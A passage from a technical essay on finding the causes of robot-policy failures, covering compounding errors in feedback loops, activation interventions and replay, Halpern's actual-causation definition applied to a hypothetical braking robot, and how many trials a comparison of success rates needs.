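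The offset is 0.1 after one step, 2.6 after ten and about 18.7 after 20. This growth can occur even when the physics is stable. If the scene alone halves any offset at each step, so that $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + u_t$, a policy with $u_t = 0.7\,x_t + 0.1$ produces the same growth because it pushes the hand further in the direction it is already off.

In both loops, the fault shifts the next position by 0.1, so a one-step test gives the same result for both. The table shows the offset after 20 steps when the investigator removes the fault at some of those steps.

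| Fault removed at | Offsets halve | Offsets grow by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| No step | 0.20 | 18.7 |
| First step only | 0.20 | 15.5 |
| Last step only | 0.10 | 18.6 |
| First ten steps | 0.20 | 2.6 |
| Last ten steps | 0.00 | 16.1 |
| Every step | 0.00 | 0.0 |

A one-step effect can therefore overstate or understate the later effect. Removing the fault at the first step changes the first position by 0.1 in both loops. After 20 steps, the difference has disappeared in the first loop and grown to 3.2 in the second.

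Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, give the general form for a small disturbance around an expert's path:

$$\delta x_{t+1} \approx (A_t + B_t K_t)\,\delta x_t + B_t\,\delta u_t.$$

Here $\delta u_t$ is the change in the action, which is the immediate effect when the intervention is a patch. $A_t$ describes how an offset in the scene evolves on its own, $B_t$ how an action moves the robot, and $K_t$ how strongly the controller responds to the offset. In the first loop, $A = B = 1$ and $K = -0.5$, so offsets halve at each step. On a real robot these quantities change during the rollout, so an offset may shrink while the arm is in free air and grow once a finger touches the bowl. The approximation assumes smooth dynamics, so it is least reliable at contact, where a difference of a millimetre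 can determine whether the finger catches the rim.

### Why logs of a working controller mislead

Many methods for finding causes in recorded data assume Faithfulness, the condition that causally linked variables are also correlated. Kennaway (2015) shows in *When causation does not imply correlation* that feedback control routinely breaks this assumption.

His simplest example is a controller that keeps a quantity $P$ at a target $R$ despite a disturbance $D$. Its output $O$ changes at a rate proportional to the remaining error:

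$$\frac{dO}{dt} = k\,(R - P), \qquad P = O + D.$$

Kennaway simulated 1,000 seconds with a fixed target and a slowly varying random disturbance. The controlled quantity $P$ had a correlation of 0.002 with the output and 0.043 with the disturbance, even though these are its only two causes. Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 in magnitude as indistinguishable from zero. The output and the disturbance had a correlation of −0.999, although the disturbance affects the output only through $P$.

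This happens because a working controller's output mirrors the disturbance and cancels it, so $P$ barely moves. The small error left in $P$ has almost no relation to the size of the output, and collecting more data doesn't change this.

A robot that holds a bowl at a constant height while someone fills it would produce a similar log. The upward command would closely follow the bowl's weight and seem unrelated to the hand's height. An investigator might then conclude that the command has no influence on the height, even though it is the only thing holding the bowl up.

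Methods like CARE that delete links between statistically independent variables could therefore delete a real link between an action and a quantity that the robot regulates well. Even when settings are chosen at random, a harmful setting can look harmless if the robot compensates for it.

Imperfect measurement hides even more. In another simulation, Kennaway left a tenth of the disturbance's variance unmeasured. The sum of the output and the measured disturbance had a correlation of only 0.13 with $P$, though it should have predicted $P$ almost perfectly. The unmeasured part was small compared with the whole disturbance but much larger than the variation left in $P$. Better control would have weakened the correlation further.

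Intervening on a regulated quantity is also difficult. Either the controller cancels the change, or the investigator overpowers the controller and drives it into a state that provides little evidence about normal operation. Kennaway gives the example of a candle placed next to a thermostat. The candle warms the thermostat, which turns the furnace down, so the rest of the room gets colder. Someone who noticed the candle's effect on the furnace might mistakenly look for a candle sensor inside it.

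The same resistance can reveal that a controller is present. Kennaway describes a test for this, which is to disturb a quantity and check whether it moves less than the physics predicts. In a simulator, an investigator could shift the robot's hand by a centimetre as it approaches the bowl. If the hand returns to its course, the policy is using feedback about its position. If it continues on a parallel path and misses by a centimetre, a memorised movement is more likely. The shift has to be small enough for a working policy to correct. On a physical arm, the motors' controllers also resist a push, so a hand that springs back is weaker evidence that the policy is using feedback.

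### How small errors compound

There are limits on how fast a cloned policy's small mistakes can compound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose the policy chooses a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert encounters, and each step costs at most 1. Over $T$ steps, its expected total cost $J$ satisfies

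$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^\ast) + T^2 \epsilon,$$

where $\pi^\ast$ is the expert. One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that can go wrong afterwards. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, the bound allows an extra cost of 10. If every mistake stayed isolated, the expected number would be 0.1. For some problems the cost really does grow with the square of $T$.

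Mistakes add less to the cost when the expert can recover from them quickly. Let $\epsilon$ now be the policy's error rate in the situations it gets itself into, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most $uT\epsilon$. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is small and the cost grows only in proportion to $T$. Ross and colleagues use this result in DAgger, a training method that lets the policy act, asks the expert what to do in the resulting situations, and retrains the policy on all the data collected so far.

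Both bounds count each action as right or wrong. This suits a choice among a few tokens, but a continuous motor command almost never matches the expert's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can come arbitrarily close to the expert and still be counted wrong 100% of the time, which makes the bounds useless. Dividing the actions into bins, as OpenVLA does, doesn't remove the problem, because the rounding errors can compound too.

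They then prove that compounding can be much worse with continuous actions. Their result concerns systems in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both under the expert's control and with no control at all. Even among these, there are problems where every smooth, deterministic policy learned from the expert's data has an error in operation of at least

$$C \min\{1.05^{H}\,\epsilon_n,\; c\},$$

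where $H$ is the number of steps, $\epsilon_n$ is the scale of the error achievable on the expert's data, $C$ is a constant, and $c$ is a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. Over 100 steps, $1.05^H$ is about 130.

The proof relies on the learner not knowing the physics. The demonstrations fit two systems, and the expert for each would destabilise the other. A learner that imitates the expert well will therefore destabilise one of them, much like the policy above that pushed the hand further off course. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control gave larger errors at first but smaller errors than every learned policy by the end, because its errors did not accumulate.

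This worst-case result shows that such systems exist, but not that a robot picking up a bowl is one of them. Varied enough demonstrations avoid the problem, and the proof doesn't apply to policies that output several actions at once or whose randomness depends on the situation. Most current VLAs have at least one of these properties. However, Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the physics may be unstable, no method that learns only from expert demonstrations can rule out exponential growth in the worst case.

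### Finding where a failure began

By the time a failure is visible, most of the current error may result from earlier errors. In the second loop, the hand moves by 3.2 in the last step, but the fault contributes only 0.1 of that. An investigator who looked for the largest jump would focus on the end of the rollout, although the fault was there from the start.

Suppose an offset above 5 after 20 steps counts as a failure. Two faulty steps at the beginning are enough to cause a failure, even if the fault then disappears, because the policy's feedback makes the offset grow. If someone changed the feedback so that offsets halved at every step, the final offset would be 0.2 with the fault still present. Most of the original policy's final offset comes from this growth. A test that removes the 0.1 that the fault adds at one step, and checks only the next position, would miss the growth.

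This is a reason to be cautious about rules that automatically assign a time to a failure, such as the one in MIND. They can work for training an alarm, but the error that led to a dropped object may have occurred long before the drop.

The proof of the $uT\epsilon$ bound suggests a more direct method. Ross and colleagues compare runs in which the policy acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert then takes over. Increasing $t$ by one shows how the total cost changes when the policy acts for one more step. In a simulator, an investigator could restore the failed rollout at successive steps and hand control to a person or a reliable controller each time. If the rescue succeeds from step 40 but fails from step 45, the failure became unavoidable between those steps, at least for that rescuer.

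The hand may still have begun to drift at step 20, when recovery was easy. To find out, the investigator can leave the policy in control and rerun the task with the suspected fault removed from step 10 onwards, then from step 20, and so on. The latest starting point that still prevents the failure shows how long the fault can act before it is too late to remove it.

### One step, a window or every step

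A one-step intervention is the cleanest way to find out what an activation does to a single decision, because the runs with and without it are identical up to that point. The intervention's total effect is often small because the policy can undo the change. Ko notes that a gripper that stops short of its goal may move towards it again.

An intervention window can cover a whole phase of the task, such as the time between the hand's arrival above the bowl and the grasp. The window's position matters as much as its length. In the table, removing the fault for the first ten steps and removing it for the last ten have opposite results in the two loops. This makes it harder to interpret the finding by Grant and colleagues that GR00T N1.5 was most sensitive to early ablation. Early features may matter more to the task, or early damage may have more time to grow. Restoring the state at the start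 of each window and measuring the offset a fixed number of steps later would help distinguish these explanations.

Intervening at every step prevents a persistent fault from coming back, so it is a good test of whether the fault is needed for the failure. It also gives side effects the most time to accumulate. A constant push towards "higher", for example, continues after the hand is high enough.

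*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that interventions of fixed strength degrade execution, so it adjusts the strength during the rollout. One version uses a PID controller, which reacts to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Another learns the adjustment by reinforcement learning. On LIBERO, adjusting the strength gave a better trade-off between steering the policy and completing the task, and the learned controller kept the success rate above the unmodified policy's. The learned controller needs separate training for each task, and the tests covered only a few steering concepts.

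Such a controller is better suited to operating a robot than to diagnosing it. It adds a second feedback loop that could compensate for the fault under investigation or for a different one. If the robot then succeeds, the investigator can't easily tell whether the steered activation caused the original failure. Recording the size of the controller's correction at each step would help, since a large correction at a particular moment would be a clue.

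### When a recording stops matching the scene

Activation injection can also introduce timing errors. The donor's activation for step 40 reflects what the donor's cameras recorded at step 40. If the patched robot is running three steps late, the donor's signal to close the gripper arrives while the hand is still above the bowl, and the early closing is an artifact of the method. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that careless timing can put the policy into an invalid state.

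The mismatch can compound. During injection at the last layer, the robot replays recorded actions, so the policy can no longer correct an offset. In the first loop, an offset of 0.1 at the start would normally halve at every step, but with replay it stays at 0.1 for the whole rollout, and any new disturbance adds to it.

One way to measure the problem is to inject a recording of the same task in the same scene, which would change nothing if the recording matched the new run perfectly. When Grant and colleagues did this with π0.5, success fell from 93.2% to 91.0% on LIBERO-Goal, from 87.6% to 87.5% on LIBERO-Object, from 92.8% to 88.2% on LIBERO-Spatial, and from 86.0% to 75.2% on LIBERO-Long. The larger drop on the longest tasks is consistent with accumulated drift, though these tasks differ from the others in more than length. Any cross-task injection on LIBERO-Long should be compared with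 the 75.2%, because replay alone lowers success by about 11 points.

Matching the recordings by phase, so that a reach replaces a reach and a grasp replaces a grasp, removes the crudest timing errors. When Grant and colleagues did this, the override rate was 94.4%, so poor timing does not explain most of the override. But the rate measures only the direction of the actions, and two reaches can still start from different places.

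Where the comparison allows it, recomputing the donor activation at every step is better. To test the effect of an instruction, the investigator can run the policy twice on the current camera images, once with each instruction, and copy the activation from the second pass into the first, so that the donor always matches the robot's current position. The same approach works for an edited image, such as one with the bowl two centimetres further away, but someone has to produce a convincing edit for every new view. Recomputing can't supply the activations of a successful past rollout, so for those it is safer to replay a short window than the full rollout.

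### How action chunks delay correction

When a policy outputs actions in chunks, "one step" can mean one action or one whole chunk. Grant and colleagues list chunks of eight actions for OpenVLA-OFT, 16 for GR00T N1.5 and 100 for ACT. So a patch to a single decision can change many movements, and the policy can't respond to the result until the robot has carried them out.

Suppose the arm in the first loop sags by 0.1 at every step, which the policy doesn't anticipate. If the policy observes the offset at every step, the offset settles at 0.2. If it instead plans eight corrections from each observation, each halving the offset it expects to remain, the sag adds 0.8 before the next observation. The hand ends up swinging between offsets of about 0.4 and 0.8. In a log of the hand's position, the policy would look unsteady, although the fault is a constant sag.

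Chunks can also prevent errors from growing. Zhang and colleagues prove that if disturbances die away without feedback from the policy, and the robot executes long enough chunks, the total error stays within a constant multiple of the training error however long the task is. The policy can't amplify an offset that it doesn't observe, and the offset has time to shrink before the next observation. The guarantee doesn't apply if the robot predicts a long chunk but executes only the first action. In manipulation, disturbances usually die away because a low-level controller tracks the commanded hand position. In a simulated tool-hanging task, executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved success.

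Varying the number of actions executed per chunk is useful for debugging and requires no retraining as long as the policy already predicts enough actions. If the missed grasp disappears when the robot executes fewer actions before replanning, an outdated observation probably contributed to it. If it disappears when the robot executes more, the policy may have been amplifying its own errors. Either change also affects when the policy plans and draws new noise, so a single successful rollout could be luck.

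## Finding the cause of one particular incident

A component may have caused a robot's failure even if the robot fails again after an investigator patches that component and reruns the task. The policy may have undone the patch at the next step, or another component may have caused the failure in the rerun. Ko proposes handling these cases with a definition of causation that philosophers and computer scientists developed for single events.

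### Why an average effect is not enough

Suppose a policy fails in 30% of a large random sample of rollouts with a component active, and in 12% of another such sample with it switched off. The component clearly causes some failures. But for any one failure that occurred while it was active, the probability that the component caused it could be anything from 60% to 100%. *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2017) gives this range for a drug trial with the same percentages.

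To see why the range is so wide, imagine 100 starting positions. The policy fails from 30 of them with the component on and from 12 with it off. If the 12 are among the 30, the component caused the other 18 failures, which is 60%. But the 12 could also be entirely different positions, from which the component rescues the robot. In that case it caused all 30. In general, if $p_1$ is the failure rate with the component and $p_0$ the rate without it, the probability of causation $PC$ satisfies

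$$\max\!\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{p_0}{p_1}\Big) \;\le\; PC \;\le\; \min\!\Big(1,\; \frac{1-p_0}{p_1}\Big).$$

If both rates are 50%, the average effect is zero and the bounds are 0 and 1, so we learn nothing about the single case from the trial.

Other data can sometimes settle the matter. In an invented lawsuit in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), a clinical trial finds that a drug barely raises the death rate. Adding records of patients who chose the drug themselves shows that none of those who died would have died without it. Recording a policy's internal activations would measure what happens between the cause and the outcome, but *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) finds that such measurements may narrow the range only modestly, even under ideal conditions.

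An investigator with a deterministic simulator can replay the failed rollout with and without the component, a comparison that a doctor testing a drug can't make on a single patient.

### A rollout as a structural causal model

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) divides the variables into those set by factors outside the model and those set by the model's equations. The values of the first group make up the context $u$. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant, and everything that depends on that variable changes accordingly.

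For a robot, Ko defines the context as the initial state, the instruction and the random seed. The policy's components at each step are the variables to investigate, and the policy and the simulator together supply the equations. Nobody has to write these equations down, because running the simulator solves them.

Halpern's definition applies only to models without cycles, in which no variable can influence itself through others. A closed loop, where actions and observations affect each other, can meet this condition if each time step has its own variables. There is then no cycle, because the gripper command at step 40 can affect the image at step 41 but not the one at step 40.

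### Halpern's definition of an actual cause

The simplest test for a cause is the but-for test, which asks whether the outcome would have occurred without the supposed cause. In a standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Her throw is plainly the cause, but it fails the test because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later if she had not thrown.

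Halpern's model has a variable for each throw ($ST$ and $BT$), one for each rock hitting the bottle ($SH$ and $BH$), and one for the bottle shattering ($BS$). The equations are

$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = BT \wedge \neg SH, \qquad BS = SH \vee BH,$$

so Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's doesn't. An assignment $X = x$ is then an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions:

1. Both $X = x$ and $\varphi$ actually happened.
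2. There are other variables $W$ and an alternative value $x'$ such that changing $X$ to $x'$, while holding $W$ at the values $w^*$ that it actually had, prevents the outcome:

$$(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\, W \leftarrow w^*]\, \neg\varphi.$$

3. No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

The symbols before the bracket mean "in model $M$ and context $u$, it is true that". In the example, Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so we may hold $BH$ at 0. If Suzy then doesn't throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw is not, because the bottle still breaks without it, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values. Two earlier versions of the definition also allowed $W$ to take values that never occurred, such as Billy not throwing, and needed an extra condition to avoid counting Billy's throw as a cause.

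Whether something counts as a cause can depend on which variables the causal model contains. Suppose two units in a policy are on at the same moment, and either is enough to close the gripper. Under Halpern's definition, neither unit alone is a cause of the early closing, but the two together are. Halpern uses the example of a forest fire started by both lightning and a match to show that adding variables for how the fire came about can make each a cause on its own. An investigator should therefore decide which components to include before running the test.

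Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that a definition of causation is the right one, and thinks the best we can do is show that it is useful. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) compares twelve formal definitions, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's.

### The degree of responsibility

A cause with one backup and a cause with ten both meet the definition. To grade them, Ko uses a measure by Chockler and Halpern called the degree of responsibility,

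$$\frac{1}{k}, \qquad k = \min\big(|X| + |W|\big),$$

where the minimum covers all the actual causes that include the component, together with the variables held fixed. A component that passes the but-for test by itself has responsibility 1. Suzy's throw has responsibility 1/2, because one has to change her throw and hold one other variable fixed. With ten backups to hold fixed, the figure is 1/11.

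If two units are on and either alone would make the gripper close early, each has responsibility 1/2, which is also its Shapley value. If the gripper closes early only when both units are on, each has responsibility 1, but its Shapley value is still 1/2, so only responsibility distinguishes the two cases. Unlike Shapley values, degrees of responsibility need not add up to the size of the outcome.

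### The fault-isolation query

Ko turns the definition into a question that an investigator can put to a simulator, called a fault-isolation query:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \langle X,\, x',\, W,\, Y \rangle.$$

$X$ is the set of components to change, $x'$ the value to give them, $W$ the backup components to hold at their values from the failed rollout, and $Y$ the outcome to measure. For the missed grasp, $X$ could be the "gripper closes next" feature, $x'$ its usual level before the hand reaches the bowl, $W$ a second feature that can also close the gripper, and $Y$ the failure predicate.

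Ko considers a query well specified if it meets four conditions:

- Scope: $X$ may include components at any step of the rollout, because a fault can build up over many steps.
- Realisability: some sequence of observations could produce the value $x'$. Otherwise the change may prevent the failure merely by disrupting the policy.
- Backups: the investigator searches for $W$ in each incident and does not fix it in advance.
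- Outcome: $Y$ is the failure predicate for the complete altered rollout, not a change in a single action.

Ko then compares six groups of existing methods, including causal scrubbing and causal abstraction, with these conditions. Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about a network by swapping in activations that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true. Causal abstraction checks whether a network's computation matches a simpler causal model.

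| Method | Scope | Realisability | Backups | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes and SAEs | No intervention | Does not apply | Does not apply | No, one step |
| Masking parts of the image | No, input only | No | No, none held | Yes |
| Activation patching | No, one step | No | No, none or fixed paths | No, one step |
| Causal scrubbing | No, one step | No | No, set by the hypothesis | No, one step |
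| Steering | Yes | No | No, none held | Yes |
| Causal abstraction | No, one step | No | No, averaged over inputs | No, one step |

The comparison describes each method's usual form, but some work on robots goes further. Grant and colleagues patched activations at every step, and Jin and colleagues measured success over whole rollouts while suppressing features. However, Zhang and colleagues' blur score measures only the change in the action, so the "yes" for masking is generous.

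The realisability column applies a stricter test than the condition as worded. An activation copied from a run on another input meets the condition because it arose from real observations, but Ko rejects it because the incident under investigation might never have produced it. The backups column shows a clearer gap, since neither Grant and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues searched for the backups active in one failed rollout.

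### The braking robot

Ko's hypothetical robot starts two metres from a person and drives towards them at 1 m/s. The failure predicate returns 1 if the robot comes within 0.3 m. Ten times a second, the policy sets the acceleration $a_t$ from three components:

$$a_t = -2\,h_t\,(1 - s_t) + g_t, \qquad g_t = 4\max(0,\; 1 - v_t).$$

The hazard signal $h_t$, which triggers braking, is 1 while the person is in view. The suppressor $s_t$, which ranges from 0 to 1, blocks that braking while the robot is working on a task. The drive $g_t$ speeds the robot up whenever its speed $v_t$ falls below 1 m/s.

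In the failed rollout the suppressor is always 1, so the hazard signal has no effect. The robot never slows down, the drive stays at zero, and the robot comes within 0.3 m of the person after 1.7 seconds. Three interventions give different results:

- *Setting the suppressor to 0 at the first step only.* The robot brakes for a tenth of a second and slows to 0.8 m/s. The drive then makes up 40% of the missing speed at every step. The robot loses about five centimetres in all, which delays the breach by a single time step, or 0.1 seconds.
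- *Setting the suppressor to 0 throughout.* The robot slows until the drive pushes as hard as the brake, which happens when $4(1 - v) = 2$, at 0.5 m/s. It still reaches the person, after 3.3 seconds.
- *Setting the suppressor to 0 throughout and holding the drive at 0.* The robot stops within half a second, after about 20 centimetres. (Taken literally, the equation would then send it into reverse, but it stays clear of the person either way.)

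The drive was at zero in the failed rollout, so the definition allows the investigator to hold it there. The suppressor is therefore an actual cause, with $X = \{s\}$, $W = \{g\}$ and a responsibility of 1/2.

This backup acts through the environment, unlike self-repair inside a network. The drive responds only after the robot has slowed down, so testing a single decision can't reveal the backup.

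Other methods give incomplete or misleading answers. Masking the person in the image changes nothing, because the suppressor blocks the braking anyway. Steering the suppressor downwards within its normal range never prevents the breach. By the equation, clamping it at −0.4, a value it can never otherwise take, would keep the robot more than 0.3 m away for the five seconds that Ko simulates. But this would overpower the drive and hide that the drive also needs repair.

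### Freezing a backup that would have responded

In the third intervention, the robot slows down while its drive stays idle. The policy would never do this, because the drive responds to any loss of speed. Ko acknowledges the problem and notes that such a verdict weakens as the altered rollout moves away from the original. The realisability condition doesn't exclude this intervention, because it covers only the suppressor's new value. The suppressor and the drive can each be at zero, but the drive can't be at zero while the robot is slow.

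Halpern discusses a case with the same structure. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so under the definition the antidote is a cause of survival. Most people would disagree, because without the antidote there would have been no poison. To fix this, Halpern excludes imagined situations that are less normal than what actually happened. The same fix would probably exclude the slow robot with the idle drive, and the suppressor would no longer count as a cause.

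The result is easier to defend as evidence about repairs, because it then doesn't depend on which definition of causation one prefers. In this simulation, changing the suppressor alone doesn't prevent the breach, disabling the drive alone changes nothing, and doing both prevents it. The faulty policy can't produce a slow robot with an idle drive, but an engineer would want that from a repaired policy, whose drive should stay off during emergency braking.

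A related weakness of the degree of responsibility is that an agent's own backup plan can lower it. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) describes an assassin who poisons a victim's water and would otherwise have made an attempt later. The backup plan reduces the assassin's responsibility from 1 to 1/2. The paper proposes a measure that ignores an agent's own backups, so the assassin's responsibility is 1 with or without the plan. Similarly, Ko's suppressor would have a responsibility of 1 in a robot without the drive, although that robot would be easier to make safe. A low degree of responsibility is therefore not a reason to delay a repair.

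The figure also depends on how the investigator divides up the network. If ten neurons jointly produced the drive and all ten had to be held at zero, the suppressor's responsibility would fall from 1/2 to 1/11, even though the robot would behave the same. Ko recognises this and suggests using SAE features as the units, because a feature comes closer than a neuron to representing a single backup.

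### Searching for backups and replaying the failure

Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is an actual cause is NP-complete. One can quickly check a proposed set of variables to hold fixed, but no known method finds such a set quickly in every case. For a cause with several variables, the problem is $D^P$-complete, because one must also show that no smaller subset of them would suffice. With only 30 possible backups, there are more than a billion sets to hold fixed, and testing each one takes a rollout.

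Ko suggests using attribution methods to draw up a shortlist, but warns that the search has to include dormant components. The drive does nothing in the failed rollout, so ranking components by their activity in that rollout would miss it. Comparing the failed rollout with the one in which the suppressor is patched would reveal the drive, which rises from 0 to 2. But in a real policy, almost everything that depends on the camera changes once the robot moves differently, so the comparison would produce a long list.

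The replay must also reproduce the original failure. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) uses the messages between software agents, robots and human supervisors to work out who was responsible for an accident. Exact replay requires fixed network weights, a seeded simulation and a server that handles one request at a time, because processing several together changes how numbers are rounded. When these conditions are not met, Du and Chen replay the incident repeatedly and report a confidence interval.

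*ReplayRCA* (2026) also uses repeated replays, to score diagnoses of failed software agents. The evaluators restore the environment to just before the step identified in the diagnosis, replace one action and let the agent continue. The score is the share of replays in which the agent completes the task. If the replays vary by chance, this share estimates how often the new action would help from that point on, but it doesn't establish what would have happened in the original attempt.

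For an accident with a physical robot, the simulator must also model the physics accurately. An investigator can check whether the unmodified replay fails in the same way and at about the same time as the robot did. If it doesn't, the altered replays are weak evidence about the accident. Even a matching failure could have a different cause, such as a simulated floor that is too slippery.

### What researchers have computed

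Ko's position paper tests the query only on the braking robot. Other researchers have computed actual causes for longer sequences of decisions, but they looked for those causes among actions and objects, not inside a network.

Even a complete search may leave an investigator with many causes to choose from. Triantafyllou and colleagues used a card game in which two cooperating agents bid cards for prizes against two opponents. They searched every combination of up to four changed actions in games with four to eight cards per player. In one tied game with five cards per player, they found 19 combinations of a cause and its supporting changes, each of which would have produced a win.

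They also propose their own definition, in which an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it. By this standard, Halpern's definition misclassified at least two of the 12 actions in half of the six-card games. When such errors were corrected, the largest total change in the two agents' degrees of responsibility ranged from 0.5 to 1.12, depending on the measure.

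*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) replaces the complete search with one that concentrates on promising combinations. In the card game Euchre with ten cards per player, the new search found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 simulated steps, whereas a complete search could take more than ten billion. These figures assume that the investigator knows every random choice in the game. When the random choices had to be inferred from the record of play, more than three quarters of the runs came within 0.25 of the correct degrees, but some errors would have remained however long the search ran. An investigator who lost the random seed of a failed rollout would face the same problem.

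*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) splits the effect of changing one action into a part that passes through the agents' later actions and a part that passes through the environment's state. A similar split for a robot could show how much the policy's later actions undo a repair.

*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement* (2024) finds the actions that caused individual failures in two simple control tasks and an F-16 flight simulation. In one flight, the aircraft failed to reach its target altitude in time because the autopilot had lowered the nose.

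*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) studies a neural network that steers a simulated car around obstacles. It distinguishes between reproducing a crash and avoiding it. In one example, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 therefore doesn't prevent the crash, but removing 1 and 3 together does. Likewise, a set of activations that can reproduce a failure in another rollout may not be the set to repair. The paper's test counts a crash into a different obstacle as a changed outcome, so an investigator would still have to check that the car finishes the course.

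A VLA has millions of activations at every step, while an obstacle is either present or absent and a card player has only a handful of options. For the missed grasp, an investigator could still run a small version of Ko's query on a shortlist of features that can close the gripper. If the gripper still closes early with the suspected feature held at its usual level, the investigator can check which other features on the shortlist have become active and hold those at their levels from the failed rollout. If the grasp then succeeds, both the suspected feature and its backup would be targets for repair. If another closing feature was already active in the failed rollout, holding it at that level won't help, and the investigator has to change both features together.

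## Checking a diagnosis with repeated trials, planted faults and repairs

Suppose an investigator holds a suspected closing feature at its usual level, and the gripper grasps the bowl in 16 of 20 attempts, compared with 12 of 20 before. The improvement could be due to chance rather than a repair. If the true success rate were 70% both times, two batches of 20 would differ by four or more successes over a fifth of the time.

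### How many rollouts a comparison needs

Let $p_0$ be the success rate without the intervention and $p_1$ the rate with it. Each condition needs roughly

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\; \frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_0 - p_1)^2}$$

rollouts. The 1.96 means that a useless intervention passes the test 5% of the time, and the 0.84 means that the test detects a real effect of the assumed size 80% of the time. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the formula gives $7.85 \times 0.25 / 0.01$, or about 200 rollouts per condition. With fewer trials, the uncertainty can exceed the effect. The 64 and 67 successes out of 100 for the two versions of π0.5 on a real robot leave a difference of 3 points, plus or minus about 13.

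Few studies on physical robots run this many trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual number at 10 to 60. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 state a number of trials. Among papers that give a number per task or condition on a real robot, the median is 15.

*RoboLab* (2026) calculates that ten trials leave a margin of about 30 points on either side of a success rate near 50%, and 19 points near 90%. The second margin would extend to 109%, so the Wilson interval, which Abuelsamen recommends, is better for small samples because it stays between 0 and 100%. For nine successes in ten trials, it runs from 60% to 98%.

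Large effects take far fewer trials to detect. Jin and colleagues ran only ten rollouts per task when they replaced OpenVLA's activations with SAE reconstructions, but success fell from 68% to zero, a drop too large to attribute to sampling error.

### Pairing the rollouts

In a simulator, an investigator can run each rollout twice from the same initial state and with the same noise, once with the intervention and once without. McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the outcome changed. If the intervention did nothing, a change would be equally likely in either direction. Six changes in the same direction would then have a probability of $2 \times (1/2)^6$, or about 3%, so six is the smallest number of changed pairs that can pass a two-sided 5% test.

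The number of pairs depends on the share $D$ of pairs whose outcome changes, as well as on the difference $d$ in success:

$$n \approx \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{D} + 0.84\sqrt{D - d^2}\big)^2}{d^2}.$$

Pairing helps most if the intervention only turns successes into failures, so that $D = d$. The table gives the rollouts per condition for a policy that normally succeeds in 90% of attempts. The figures in the last row are rough because both formulas are less accurate for small samples.

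| Success with the intervention | Separate samples | Pairs, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 680 | 155 |
| 80% | 200 | 76 |
| 70% | 60 | 37 |
| 50% | 17 | 17 |

In the worst case, the two outcomes in a pair are unrelated, and pairing doesn't reduce the number of trials needed. For a fall from 90% to 80%, $D$ is then 0.26, and the investigator needs about 200 pairs. Abuelsamen recommends 57 pairs for detecting a 20-point difference between two policies, assuming that the outcome differs within 30% of pairs. Robot papers don't report this share, and a small pilot run would give a better estimate for the policy being tested.

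Using the same noise keeps two rollouts similar only while the policy receives the same observations. Once the arm's position differs between them, their outcomes become less closely related and pairing helps less. Pairing is still worthwhile because it takes no extra effort in a simulator. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* tested the full and reduced versions of MolmoBot on identical episodes, but reported a separate margin of error of 1.7 points for each. Counting the episodes whose outcome differed between the two versions would probably have given a more precise comparison.

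On a physical robot, paired trials can match only approximately. Abuelsamen describes a protocol by Kress-Gazit and colleagues in which the operator overlays a reference image on the live camera view to put the objects back in place. The operator alternates between the policies so that fading light or a warming motor affects both equally, and does not know which policy is running. Someone who did not write the success criteria scores the attempts.

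### Trials that are not independent

All these formulas assume independent trials. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated robot does a series of jobs without a reset, so each job begins in the state the last one left. Treating the jobs as independent trials would understate the uncertainty, so the paper recommends counting each whole run as one trial or modelling the dependence between jobs.

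The same problem arises when an investigator reruns a few starting positions many times. If $N$ rollouts come in groups of $m$ from the same starting position, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the rollouts are worth only about

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

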